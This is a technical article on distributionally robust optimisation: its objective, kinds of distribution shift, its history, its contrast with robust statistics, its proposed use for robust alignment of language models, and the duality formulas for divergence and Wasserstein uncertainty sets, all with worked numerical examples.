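# Distributionally robust optimisation as a basis for robust alignment, and its record beyond language models

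## Training for the worst plausible distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for choosing a model, or making any other decision, when the probability distribution behind the data is uncertain. The modeller decides which distributions are plausible, works out how badly each candidate model would perform under the distribution least favourable to it, and chooses the candidate whose worst result is least bad. The method comes largely from operations research, the mathematics of planning and stock-keeping, and has relatives in statistics, control theory and economics. Machine-learning researchers adopted it to deal with models that perform well on average but badly for particular people or places. Some now propose it for alignment, the task of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, hoping that good behaviour will survive a change of users or circumstances.

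### Ordinary training

Training a model usually means minimising an average. Write $z_1,\dots,z_n$ for the $n$ training examples. An example is typically a pair $z=(x,y)$ of an input $x$, say a chest X-ray, and a label $y$, say the diagnosis. The model has adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, which may take any value in a set $\Theta$. A loss function $\ell(\theta,z)$ measures how wrong the model with parameters $\theta$ is on the example $z$. Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), solves

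$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,z_i).$$

The case for this rule assumes that the training examples are independent draws from some distribution $P$ and that later data will also come from $P$. With enough examples, the average training loss is close to the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,Z)]$, where $Z$ is a new example drawn from $P$, so a model with a low training average will also have a low average loss in use. The argument no longer applies if later data come from a different distribution. A model can also have a low average loss but very high losses on a small part of the data, and if that part makes up a larger share of later data, the average rises.

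A difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data met in use is a distribution shift. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derived a limit on how much an ordinarily trained model can suffer from one. Its excess loss in the new environment is at most

$$L\cdot d(P_S,P_T)+C.$$

Here $P_S$ is the training distribution, $P_T$ is the new one, and $d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving probability mass. $L$ limits how steeply the loss can change as a data point moves, and $C$ covers the remaining terms, such as sampling error. They also constructed an example in which the loss grows in proportion to the distance, so no proof can rule out that growth for ordinary training in general.

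### The robust objective

DRO puts a set of distributions where ordinary training has one:

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set (called the "ambiguity set" in many papers), $Q$ is a distribution in it, and $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)]$ is the expected loss when fresh examples come from $Q$. The inner maximum is the expected loss of $\theta$ under the worst distribution in the set, and the outer minimum selects the $\theta$ for which this loss is lowest. (Papers usually write a supremum instead of a maximum, since the worst case may be a limit that no distribution in the set attains.) In most versions, $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution within a chosen distance, the radius, of a nominal distribution, usually that of the training data.

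The effect of DRO depends on how large the set of distributions is. If the set holds only the training distribution, the sample version of the problem is ordinary training, as Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*. Rahimian and Mehrotra, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider the opposite extreme, where the set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes. DRO then becomes classical robust optimisation, which prepares for the worst outcome, however unlikely it is.

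For example, a majority group might supply 90% of the data and a minority group 10%, with two models to choose from.

| | Loss on majority | Loss on minority | Average at 90/10 | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Ordinary training picks A, because 0.17 is less than 0.21. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains every mixture of the two groups, from all majority to all minority, the worst case for both A and B is the all-minority population. A has a loss of 0.80 there and B has 0.30, so DRO picks B.

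If the minority's share of the population is $p$, A's expected loss is $0.10+0.70p$ and B's is $0.20+0.10p$, so B is better on average once $p$ exceeds $1/6$, or about 17%. DRO's choice between them therefore depends on the size of the uncertainty set. If the modeller admits only shares up to 15%, the worst-case expected losses are 0.205 for A and 0.215 for B, and DRO chooses A, as ordinary training does. With a limit of 30%, the losses are 0.31 and 0.23, and DRO chooses B.

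With a continuous range of parameters, the method finds compromises instead of switching between two models. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider estimating one central value for a mixture of populations. Suppose nine-tenths of the data scatter around 0 and one-tenth around 10. Minimising the average squared error gives the overall mean, 1. As the uncertainty set widens to include ever smaller subpopulations, the DRO estimate moves towards the point that minimises the greatest distance to any population's centre, which here is 5. This doesn't require labels for which population each data point belongs to. Ignoring the scatter within each population, moving the estimate from 1 to 5 lowers the worst squared error from 81 to 25 but raises the average from 9 to 25.

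### Kinds of shift

In the two-model example, only the shares of the groups changed. Other things can change too, and it matters which. The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, where $p(x)$ is how often each input occurs and $p(y\mid x)$ is the rule that links an input to its label. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by which factor changes.

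In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes but $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a clinic may begin to receive older patients, while a given set of symptoms still indicates the same illness with the same probability. A model flexible enough to have learned $p(y\mid x)$ for all inputs could in principle still predict well, but it makes errors where it saw few examples and learned $p(y\mid x)$ badly. In a label shift, the frequency of each label $p(y)$ changes, as when a disease becomes more common, but the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x\mid y)$, stays the same.

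In a sub-population shift, the data are a mixture of $K$ groups, $\sum_{k}\alpha_k\,p_k(x,y)$, and the weights change from $\alpha_k$ to $\beta_k$ while each group's distribution $p_k$ stays the same. This is the shift in the table above, and DRO suits it well because a model that performs tolerably on every group also performs tolerably on every mixture of them.

Concept shift, in which the rule $p(y\mid x)$ itself changes, is harder. It typically happens because something outside the recorded inputs has changed. The thesis gives the extreme example of a yes-or-no task in which the probabilities of the two answers swap for every input. A classifier with an error rate of $e$ before the swap has an error rate of $1-e$ after it. If the uncertainty set contains both versions, no classifier can have a worst-case error below one half, so tossing a coin, which requires no learning, is an optimal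 robust answer. This over-pessimism results from making the uncertainty set too wide.

This harder kind of shift is common in real data. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 172 pairs of training and target distributions from eight tabular datasets. It found that changes in the rule linking inputs to labels were more common than changes in the inputs, though machine-learning research has concentrated on changes in the inputs.

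### What the guarantee covers

Write $R(\theta)$ for the worst-case loss $\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)]$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)]\le R(\theta)\quad\text{for every } Q\in\mathcal{U}.$$

This bound follows from the definition of a maximum. It holds for any model, including one from ordinary training, but DRO finds the model with the smallest bound, as Duchi and Namkoong note. In the example, model B's expected loss is at most 0.30 whatever the mix of the two groups, while model A's can be as high as 0.80.

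The bound applies only to distributions in the set. Suppose the minority's circumstances change, and B's loss on that group rises from 0.30 to 0.60. In a population split evenly between the groups, B's expected loss is now 0.40. This does not violate the guarantee, because the new distribution is not a mixture of the old groups.

The bound also does not guarantee that DRO will beat ordinary training on the shift that actually occurs. A is the better model at the original 10% share and remains better up to one sixth. Duchi and Namkoong say that their own formulation does not by itself guarantee an improvement on shifts other than the worst case. They ran a simulation with 100 training points in five dimensions, in which a plane separated two classes and a tenth of the labels were wrong. They then rotated the plane for the test data. Ordinary training had the lowest average loss without rotation,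 while the most robust of their models had the lowest under large rotations. However, a model with a lower loss can still classify badly. At the largest rotation, the correct rule is the exact reverse of the one in the training data, so a model that learned the training rule well is wrong most of the time.

Choosing the radius involves a trade-off, which Li and colleagues show in a bound they derive for DRO. The bound for ordinary training includes the full distance between the old distribution and the new one. The DRO bound instead includes the distance from the new distribution to the nearest member of the uncertainty set, which is zero if the set contains it, plus a penalty that grows with the radius. The set therefore needs to be large enough to include the new distribution, but making it too large sacrifices performance to guard against shifts that never occur. Li and colleagues add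 that without information about the shift beyond the training sample, reliable learning under arbitrary changes is generally impossible.

Even partial knowledge of the shift helps, and the better method depends on what is known. Li and colleagues compared DRO with robust satisficing, which fixes an acceptable loss and limits how fast the loss may grow with distance from the training distribution. DRO did better when the modeller knew the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing could do better when the modeller knew the direction but underestimated the size by a large enough margin.

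A radius is a crude description of a shift because, as Yang and colleagues observe, it limits how far the distribution may move but not how it moves. A ball large enough to include the shifts that matter may also include many that the process behind the data could never produce, while a smaller ball may leave out relevant ones. Yang and colleagues propose using causal assumptions about which relationships can change. This narrows the set to more plausible shifts, but the protection then depends on the assumptions being right.

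### Where the method comes from

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the maximin rule in work published between 1939 and 1950. The rule is to choose the decision whose worst outcome is least bad, and in its textbook form it uses no probabilities. Optimisation under uncertainty began instead with stochastic programming, which minimises expected loss under a distribution that the planner is assumed to know. George Dantzig and Martin Beale introduced it independently in 1955, according to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024).

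In RAND's *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958), Herbert Scarf studied a buyer who must order stock before knowing demand. The buyer risks unsold goods by ordering too much and lost sales by ordering too little. Scarf assumed that the buyer knows only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order with the highest expected profit under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. Rahimian and Mehrotra regard this as arguably the first use of distributionally robust optimisation.

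Delage and Ye (2010) introduced the name half a century later, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*. Their uncertainty set contains distributions whose mean is close to the estimated mean and whose spread is within a multiple of the estimated covariance. Such moment-based sets often lead to problems that computers can solve efficiently. But very different distributions can share a mean and a covariance, so the set contains implausible distributions however much data the modeller collects.

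Kuhn and colleagues credit the next step to Ben-Tal, den Hertog and co-authors in 2013 and to Wang, Glynn and Ye in 2016. Both groups defined the set as a neighbourhood of a reference distribution, usually the distribution of the observed data. Ben-Tal's group measured distance with divergences, which quantify how strongly one distribution reweights another, and others later extended the approach to Wasserstein distances. The neighbourhood's radius is adjustable, so the set can shrink towards the true distribution as data accumulate.

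Economists had meanwhile given the worst-case rule a foundation in the theory of choice. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described how many people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls over one whose proportions they do not know. Ordinary expected utility does not explain this preference. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a theory in which people judge each option by its lowest expected utility across a set of distributions. This is the DRO objective with the sign reversed. The theory shows that the rule is a coherent attitude to unknown probabilities, but not that engineers should adopt it.

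Some well-known machine learning techniques are exactly equivalent to DRO with a suitable set of distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews these results, which cover ridge regression and the LASSO. Both techniques penalise large parameters to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in a small sample, so the equivalence is good evidence that DRO can control overfitting. It is weaker evidence that DRO can handle distribution shift, because most of the theory lets the set's radius shrink to zero as the sample grows, and a vanishing radius protects only against sampling error. Duchi and Namkoong instead held the radius fixed, so that protection against a changed population remains however large the sample is.

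### The contrast with robust statistics

Distributionally robust optimisation shares the word "robust" with an older field, robust statistics. Kuhn and colleagues trace the phrase "distributional robustness" to Peter Huber, who used it in 1981 for methods that withstand outliers. The shared vocabulary is misleading because the two approaches can treat the same data in opposite ways.

Blanchet and colleagues explain the difference by the order of events. DRO concerns a change that comes after the decision: the training data are sound, the modeller commits to a model, and then the environment moves. Since the modeller cannot respond any more, it makes sense to plan for the worst. Robust statistics concerns contamination that came before the decision. Some records are corrupt, the future will resemble the clean part of the data, and the statistician can still try to undo the damage. That calls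 for an optimistic rule,

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)],$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of distributions that the data might have had before the contamination. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) likewise treats the pessimistic and optimistic rules as two ways of using a set of distributions around the training data.

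Suppose the 10% in the table are records that a faulty instrument garbled, rather than a minority of people. A statistician who may set aside up to a tenth of the data scores A at 0.10 and B at 0.20, and correctly chooses A, because future data will contain no garbled records. DRO would choose B and lose accuracy on the genuine cases. The two approaches differ in the same way in the estimation example. With nine-tenths of the data around 0 and one-tenth around 10, the median, a classic robust estimate, stays close to 0, the mean is 1, and the DRO estimate moves towards 5. Blanchet and colleagues cite a result that derives the median from an optimistic reweighting of the data.

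A high loss may indicate a neglected group or a typing error, and a modeller needs to know how the data was produced to tell which. Applying DRO to data that contains errors risks using the model's capacity to fit them.

### Robust alignment

Robust alignment means that a system trained to act on human intentions continues to do so when its users, their requests or the circumstances differ from those in training. DRO seems to suit this goal because developers can specify the changes a system should withstand, then minimise its loss under the worst of them. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes it for language models whose users' preferences change over time, after finding that a standard method of training on preferences does worse when the preferences in evaluation differ from those in training. *TPO* (2026) distinguishes changes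 in the shares of different user groups, in the prompts each group writes, and in the preferences its members hold. A worst-case guarantee also seems closer to what people want from a safe system than an average-case one. But the guarantee covers only the changes the developer included, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that robustness to those "is not universal alignment". DRO also takes the loss function as given. If the people who supplied the preference labels all made the same mistake throughout, reweighting their judgements doesn't correct it, and a model can have a small worst-case loss while doing the wrong thing for everyone.

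## Uncertainty sets and how the worst case is computed

The inner maximum in the DRO objective is taken over all the distributions in the uncertainty set. There are usually infinitely many, so a computer cannot try each in turn. For the sets in common use, a result from optimisation theory called duality replaces the search with an easier problem, often a minimisation over one or two numbers. Its form depends on how the modeller measures the distance between distributions. Papers often describe the inner maximum as the move of an adversary, who picks the distribution after seeing the model. The adversary reweights the existing examples if the set is built on a divergence, and moves them to new places if it is built on the Wasserstein distance.

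Suppose a model has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0 on five training examples. Their mean is 0.6 and their variance is 0.5.

### Reweighting the examples

In the training data, each example has probability $1/5$. The adversary changes the probability of example $i$ to $q_i$. The example's relative weight is $w_i=q_i/(1/5)$, so an example with $w_i=2$ counts twice as much as before. Relative weights cannot be negative and must average 1. With no other restriction, the adversary would put all the probability on the fifth example, and the worst case would be 2.0. A divergence-based set limits how uneven the weights may be.

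The simplest limit is a cap of $1/\alpha$ on every relative weight. The adversary does best by giving the examples with the largest losses as much weight as the cap allows, so the worst case is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the losses. Specialists in financial risk call this average the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With $\alpha=40\%$ the cap is 2.5, so no example can have a probability above one half. The adversary puts half on the loss of 2.0 and half on the loss of 0.4, and the worst case is 1.2. This set contains every subpopulation that makes up at least 40% of the data, so a model with a low CVaR does tolerably well on all of them.

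Bounding an f-divergence limits how uneven the weights are overall. The divergence is $\mathbb{E}_P[f(w)]$, where $P$ is the training distribution and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$, so it is zero when every weight is 1. The chi-squared divergence uses $f(w)=(w-1)^2/2$, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses $f(w)=w\log w$, with natural logarithms.

The chi-squared worst case takes only a few lines to derive. Write $\ell$ for the loss on an example and $\bar\ell$ for the mean loss. Because the weights average 1, the reweighted loss is

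$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell]=\bar\ell+\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)(\ell-\bar\ell)].$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$. In a set of radius $\rho$, $\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)^2]$ is at most $2\rho$, so the worst case is at most

$$\bar\ell+\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}.$$

The adversary reaches this value by making $w-1$ proportional to $\ell-\bar\ell$. For the five losses and a radius of 0.04, the value is $0.6+\sqrt{2\times0.04\times0.5}=0.6+0.2=0.8$, and the relative weights are 0.80, 0.84, 0.88, 0.92 and 1.56. The formula is exact as long as no weight is negative, which holds in this example up to a radius of 1. Beyond that it is only an upper bound. Kuhn and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence without the factor of one half, so their radius of 0.08 gives the same set as a radius of 0.04 here. Radii from different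 papers are comparable only if the papers define the divergence in the same way.

KL, chi-squared and CVaR adversaries can only reweight examples that are already in the data. If every training image came from one make of scanner, no reweighting produces an image from another make. A total variation set of radius $r$ is less strict, because it lets the adversary move a share $r$ of the probability to any outcome, including one absent from the data. Other sets are stricter. Some allow reweighting only of whole predefined groups. In control problems, some allow changes only to the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

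### The Kullback-Leibler worst case

The KL divergence of a distribution $Q$ from the training distribution $P$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the original probability of example $i$. The adversary wants the largest expected loss $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$ among distributions with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho$.

The derivation starts by putting a price $\lambda>0$ on divergence. For any $Q$ in the set, $\rho-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is at least zero, so adding $\lambda$ times that quantity cannot lower the expected loss:

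$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \lambda\rho+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\big).$$

The next step is to find the $Q$ for which the bracket is largest. Define a distribution $Q^*$ whose probabilities are the original ones multiplied by an exponential of the loss:

$$q_i^*=\frac{p_i\,e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{M},\qquad M=\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big].$$

Taking logarithms gives $\ell_i=\lambda\log(q_i^*/p_i)+\lambda\log M$. Averaging this over $Q$ and substituting it into the bracket gives

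$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\lambda\log M-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The bracket is therefore largest at $Q=Q^*$, where it equals $\lambda\log M$. So for every $Q$ in the set and every $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big].$$

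It remains to show that some $\lambda$ turns this bound into an equality. When $\lambda$ is very large, $Q^*$ is almost the same as $P$. As $\lambda$ falls, $Q^*$ concentrates on the large losses and its divergence from $P$ grows. At the value of $\lambda$ where the divergence equals $\rho$, $Q^*$ belongs to the set and its expected loss equals the right-hand side. No other $\lambda$ can give a smaller right-hand side, since it is always an upper bound. Hence

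$$\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\min_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

If the radius is very large, the divergence of $Q^*$ never reaches it. With five equally likely examples and a single largest loss, the divergence is at most $\log 5\approx1.61$, which it equals when all the probability is on one example. At that radius or above, the worst case is the largest loss, and the formula approaches it as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

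For the five losses and $\lambda=1$, the exponentials are 1.105, 1.221, 1.350, 1.492 and 7.389. Dividing each by their sum, 12.557, gives the adversary's probabilities, which are about 9%, 10%, 11%, 12% and 59%. The expected loss under these probabilities is about 1.285. The logarithm of the average exponential is 0.921, and the difference, 0.364, is the divergence of $Q^*$ from the training distribution. So $\lambda=1$ is the right value for a radius of 0.364. At that radius, the right-hand side is 1.285 for $\lambda=1$, lower than the 1.436 for $\lambda=0.5$ and the 1.473 for $\lambda=2$.

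The same argument works for other divergences. Blanchet and colleagues give the general form,

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0,\ \mu}\Big\{\mu+\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\lambda f^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\mu}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\},$$

where $f^*(t)=\max_{s\ge0}\,(st-f(s))$. The number $\lambda$ is again the price of divergence, and $\mu$ makes the weights average 1. For KL, solving for $\mu$ leads back to the formula above. For CVaR the expression reduces to the minimum over $\mu$ of $\mu+\mathbb{E}_P[\max(\ell-\mu,0)]/\alpha$. With $\mu=0.4$ this is $0.4+0.32/0.4=1.2$, the same figure as before.

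The dual makes training practical because it adds only two unknowns, however many examples there are. A training program can minimise over $\lambda$, $\mu$ and the model's parameters together. Alternatively, at each step it can find the worst-case weights for the current model, then update the parameters using the gradients of the individual losses multiplied by those weights. If each example's loss is convex in the parameters, the worst case is convex too, because it is a maximum of weighted averages with non-negative weights. For convex losses, Levy and co-authors developed a method in 2020 that uses small random batches, and Blanchet and colleagues note that the computation it needs does not depend on the number of examples or their dimension. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so training them is not guaranteed to find the best parameters.

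### What a wrong label does

If the model is right about the fifth example and the label is wrong, the KL adversary with radius 0.364 still gives that example about 59% of the weight. The weights multiply the gradients, so most of the parameter update then comes from the wrong label.

This can change which model DRO selects. Model C has the five losses above, and model D has losses of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. D fits the mislabelled example better than C does, but it is worse on the other four.

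| Criterion | Weight on fifth example, model C | Value for C | Value for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (ordinary training) | 20% | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.04 | 31% | 0.800 | 0.740 |
| CVaR, worst 40% | 50% | 1.200 | 0.850 |
| KL, radius 0.364 | 59% | 1.285 | 0.816 |
| Mean of the four correct examples | 0% | 0.250 | 0.650 |

Ordinary training picks C, which is much better than D on the correctly labelled data. All three robust criteria, even the mildest, pick D. That choice would be defensible only if the fifth example were an accurate record from a neglected group, which no one can tell from the losses alone.

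The harm from a mislabelled example depends on how the modeller limits the adversary. A fixed radius caps the weight on any single example. With five examples and a KL radius of 0.364, the cap is about 59%, however large the example's loss becomes. Some formulations instead fix the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ and let the radius vary. If $\lambda$ stays at 1 and the loss on the mislabelled example rises from 2 to 5, its weight rises from 59% to 97%.

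With CVaR, trying to protect smaller groups also gives mislabelled examples more influence. Suppose 1% of the labels in a dataset are wrong and those examples have the highest losses. They make up 2.5% of the worst 40% of the data, but 20% of the worst 5%.

### Moving the examples

A Wasserstein adversary leaves each example's probability alone and changes the example itself. In symbols, the Wasserstein distance is

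$$W(Q,P)=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c(Z,Z')\big],$$

where $\pi$ is a plan for how much probability to carry from each point $Z'$ of $P$ to each point $Z$ of $Q$, and $c(Z,Z')$ is the cost per unit. If the cost is ordinary distance, this is the 1-Wasserstein distance. The radius is then a travel budget: the average distance that the examples may move.

The five losses alone do not determine the worst case, because it also depends on how fast the loss changes as an example moves. If the loss can rise by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then, as Kuhn and colleagues show, the worst case over a 1-Wasserstein set of radius $r$ is at most

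$$\bar\ell+rL.$$

With $L=2$ and $r=0.1$, the bound is $0.6+0.2=0.8$. The adversary could move every example by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss fastest, or move one example by 0.5 and leave the others where they are. Either plan adds 0.2 to the average loss if the slope stays at 2 throughout the move. The bound is exact when the loss is a convex function of the data point and the points may move anywhere in space. For more complicated losses it can be loose, and even $L$ can be intractable to compute.

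There is a dual for this set too. If the adversary pays the $p$-th power of the distance $\lVert z-Z\rVert$ and the budget is $r^p$, the worst case is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r^p+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_z\big(\ell(z)-\lambda\lVert z-Z\rVert^p\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving a training example. For each example $Z$, the adversary looks for a point $z$ that maximises the rise in loss minus the penalty for moving from $Z$ to $z$. This replaces the search over distributions with a separate search around each example.

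The search resembles adversarial training, in which developers perturb inputs to mislead a model and then train it on the results. Adversarial training usually limits how far each input may move, while a Wasserstein set limits only the average distance. For a neural network, the search is hard because the loss can have many peaks as the input varies. Sinha and co-authors made it manageable in 2018 by subtracting $\lambda$ times the squared distance from the loss and keeping $\lambda$ high, as Kuhn and colleagues explain. The subtracted term then curves downwards more strongly than the loss can curve upwards, so there is only one peak. Because a high $\lambda$ corresponds to a small radius, the method handles only modest perturbations.

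Wasserstein sets can contain inputs that nobody has observed, but the cost function has to reflect which changes are plausible. In an investment example from Blanchet and colleagues, the cost of changing an asset's past return depends on how volatile traders expect the asset to be, which the modeller infers from option prices. Large changes have a lower cost for assets that traders expect to be volatile than for those they consider safe, so the adversary uses less of its budget on improbable crashes. In classification, many formulations set an infinite cost on changing a label. The adversary can then alter a patient's measurements but not the diagnosis, so the model gets no protection against a shift in how measurements relate to diagnoses.

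Blanchet and colleagues describe a construction from 2023 that combines the two kinds of adversary. It penalises both reweighting and movement, and the reweighting and Wasserstein sets are its two extremes.

### The link to regularisation

Ridge regression and the LASSO are forms of regularisation, which means they add a penalty to the average loss. They are equivalent to DRO only under specific conditions, but when those hold, a modeller can see from the penalty how robustness to a given uncertainty set constrains the parameters.

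Chi-squared DRO penalises the standard deviation of the losses, as the derivation above showed, though many papers call this a variance penalty. It is exact if no weight would become negative. For other f-divergences the result is an approximation for small radii. Blanchet and colleagues state it for bounded losses and a function $f$ that is smooth near 1 with positive curvature there:

$$\text{worst case}\approx\bar\ell+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{f''(1)}\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}.$$

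For KL, $f''(1)=1$, so at a radius of 0.04 the approximation for the five losses is 0.80, while the true worst case is about 0.81. The gap is wider at a radius of 0.364, where the approximation is 1.20 and the true value is 1.285, because at a large radius the KL worst case also depends on how extreme the single high loss is.

A modeller could instead penalise variance directly, but the problem can then be intractable even when the losses are convex. DRO gives nearly the same penalty for small radii and keeps the problem convex.

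Wasserstein sets penalise how sensitive the loss is to changes in the data. The clearest case is linear regression with squared error, where the model predicts $y$ by $\theta x$ and the residual is $e=y-\theta x$. Suppose that the adversary may change $x$ by an amount $\Delta$ but must leave $y$ alone, and that the average of $\Delta^2$ may not exceed $\delta$. The new residual is $e-\theta\Delta$. By the triangle inequality, its root mean square is at most that of the old residuals plus $|\theta|\sqrt\delta$. The adversary reaches this limit by moving each example in proportion to its residual, so the worst case is

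$$\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[e^2]}+\sqrt{\delta}\,|\theta|\Big)^2.$$

If the five losses are squared residuals, $\theta=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the worst case is $(\sqrt{0.6}+0.1)^2\approx0.765$.

With several inputs, the penalty depends on how the modeller measures movement. If the length of a move is the largest change in any one input, $|\theta|$ becomes the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, and the problem is exactly the square-root LASSO, a regression method from 2011 that tends to set unhelpful parameters to zero. The examples affect the objective only through their mean squared error, so a mislabelled example gets no more weight than squared error already gives it, unlike under KL or CVaR.

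A related result applies to classifiers such as logistic regression and support vector machines, whose losses depend on a weighted sum of the inputs and rise by at most one unit per unit change in that sum. If the cost is distance rather than squared distance and labels cannot change, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus $\delta$ times a norm of the parameters.

The penalty depends on what the adversary may do. Blanchet and colleagues report that ridge regression, which penalises the squared size of the parameters, follows from requiring that the adversary's moves from each original point average to zero. The adversary can then scatter the examples but not push them systematically in one direction. In the one-input case, the term that combines $e$ and $\Delta$ disappears and the worst case is $\mathbb{E}_P[e^2]+\delta\theta^2$. With the numbers above, this is 0.61, compared with 0.765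 for an adversary with the same budget but without this requirement.

AdaBoost and dropout also have DRO versions. AdaBoost, which builds a classifier in rounds and gives more weight each time to the examples it still gets wrong, corresponds to a divergence-based set. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs or units during training, corresponds to an adversary that multiplies the inputs by random errors.

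The exact Wasserstein results depend on simple model structure, so they do not apply to neural networks. For a smooth loss and a small radius, using a Wasserstein set with $p>1$ approximately adds a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This penalty discourages sharp changes in the loss when the data change slightly, but we can infer little from the small-radius approximation about behaviour far from the training examples.

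### Choosing the radius

If the aim is to allow for sampling error, the modeller can use statistical theory to choose a radius for which the set contains the true distribution behind the data with, say, 95% probability. Then, with at least that probability, every model's true expected loss is no more than its worst-case loss. This holds for any sample size, and it applies to the model DRO selects even though DRO uses the same data to select it. The minimum value of the DRO objective is therefore, with at least the same probability, an upper bound on the selected model's expected loss on new data from the same source.

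Such certificates can be very cautious. For a Wasserstein set and data with $d$ numbers per example, where $d$ is more than 2, the necessary radius shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$ as the number of examples $n$ grows. Halving the radius takes $2^d$ times as much data, or about a thousand times as much when $d = 10$. For KL and chi-squared sets, the approach fails completely if the data come from a continuous distribution, because these sets contain only reweightings of the observed points, which are never continuous.

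A set can be useful without containing the true distribution. It is enough that it allows for the likely error in the quantity of interest. Blanchet and colleagues describe a rule of this kind, under which the radius shrinks as $1/n$. For the mean loss of one fixed model, a 95% confidence level and a divergence with $f''(1)=1$, the radius is about $1.92/n$. Substituting this into the chi-squared formula gives

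$$\bar\ell+1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)/n},$$

which is the upper end of the textbook 95% confidence interval for the mean. The radius of 0.04 in the worked example is the right size for about 48 examples. Unlike the certificate above, this rule is accurate only for large samples.

Cross-validation is a more empirical way to choose the radius. The modeller trains with several radii, measures each model's loss on data held back from training, and keeps the radius with the lowest loss. If the held-back data are a random part of the same dataset, this finds the radius that best controls overfitting, but it doesn't test robustness to distribution shift. To test robustness to a new hospital, the modeller has to hold back all the data from some hospitals.

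A radius that is right for sampling error can be far too small for a real change in the population. Suppose the fifth example represents a group whose share of the population rises from 20% in training to 40% afterwards. The expected loss becomes $0.4\times2.0+0.6\times0.25=0.95$, which exceeds the worst case of 0.8. The chi-squared divergence of the new population from the old is 0.125, well outside the radius of 0.04. Collecting more data from the old population widens the gap. With 4,800 examples of the same mean and variance, the rule gives a radius of 0.0004 and a worst case of 0.62. This is a good bound for the original population, but the expected loss in the new one is still 0.95.

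When the radius shrinks in this way, DRO also has no general advantage over ordinary training in large samples. Blanchet and colleagues point out that the two methods' parameter estimates have the same variance in the limit, but DRO adds a bias of order $1/\sqrt n$. Its mean squared error is therefore higher if there is no shift. They see a case for DRO when data are scarce relative to the complexity of the problem, or when the aim is to guard against another risk, such as poor performance on a subpopulation.

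Guarding against a shift requires a radius that stays fixed as the data grow. Finite-sample results for this case show that, as the sample grows, the trained model's worst-case loss over a set of that radius around the true training distribution gets closer to the lowest that any available model could achieve. With enough data, DRO can therefore come close to solving the problem the modeller posed, but these results do not show that the set contains the population the model will be used on.

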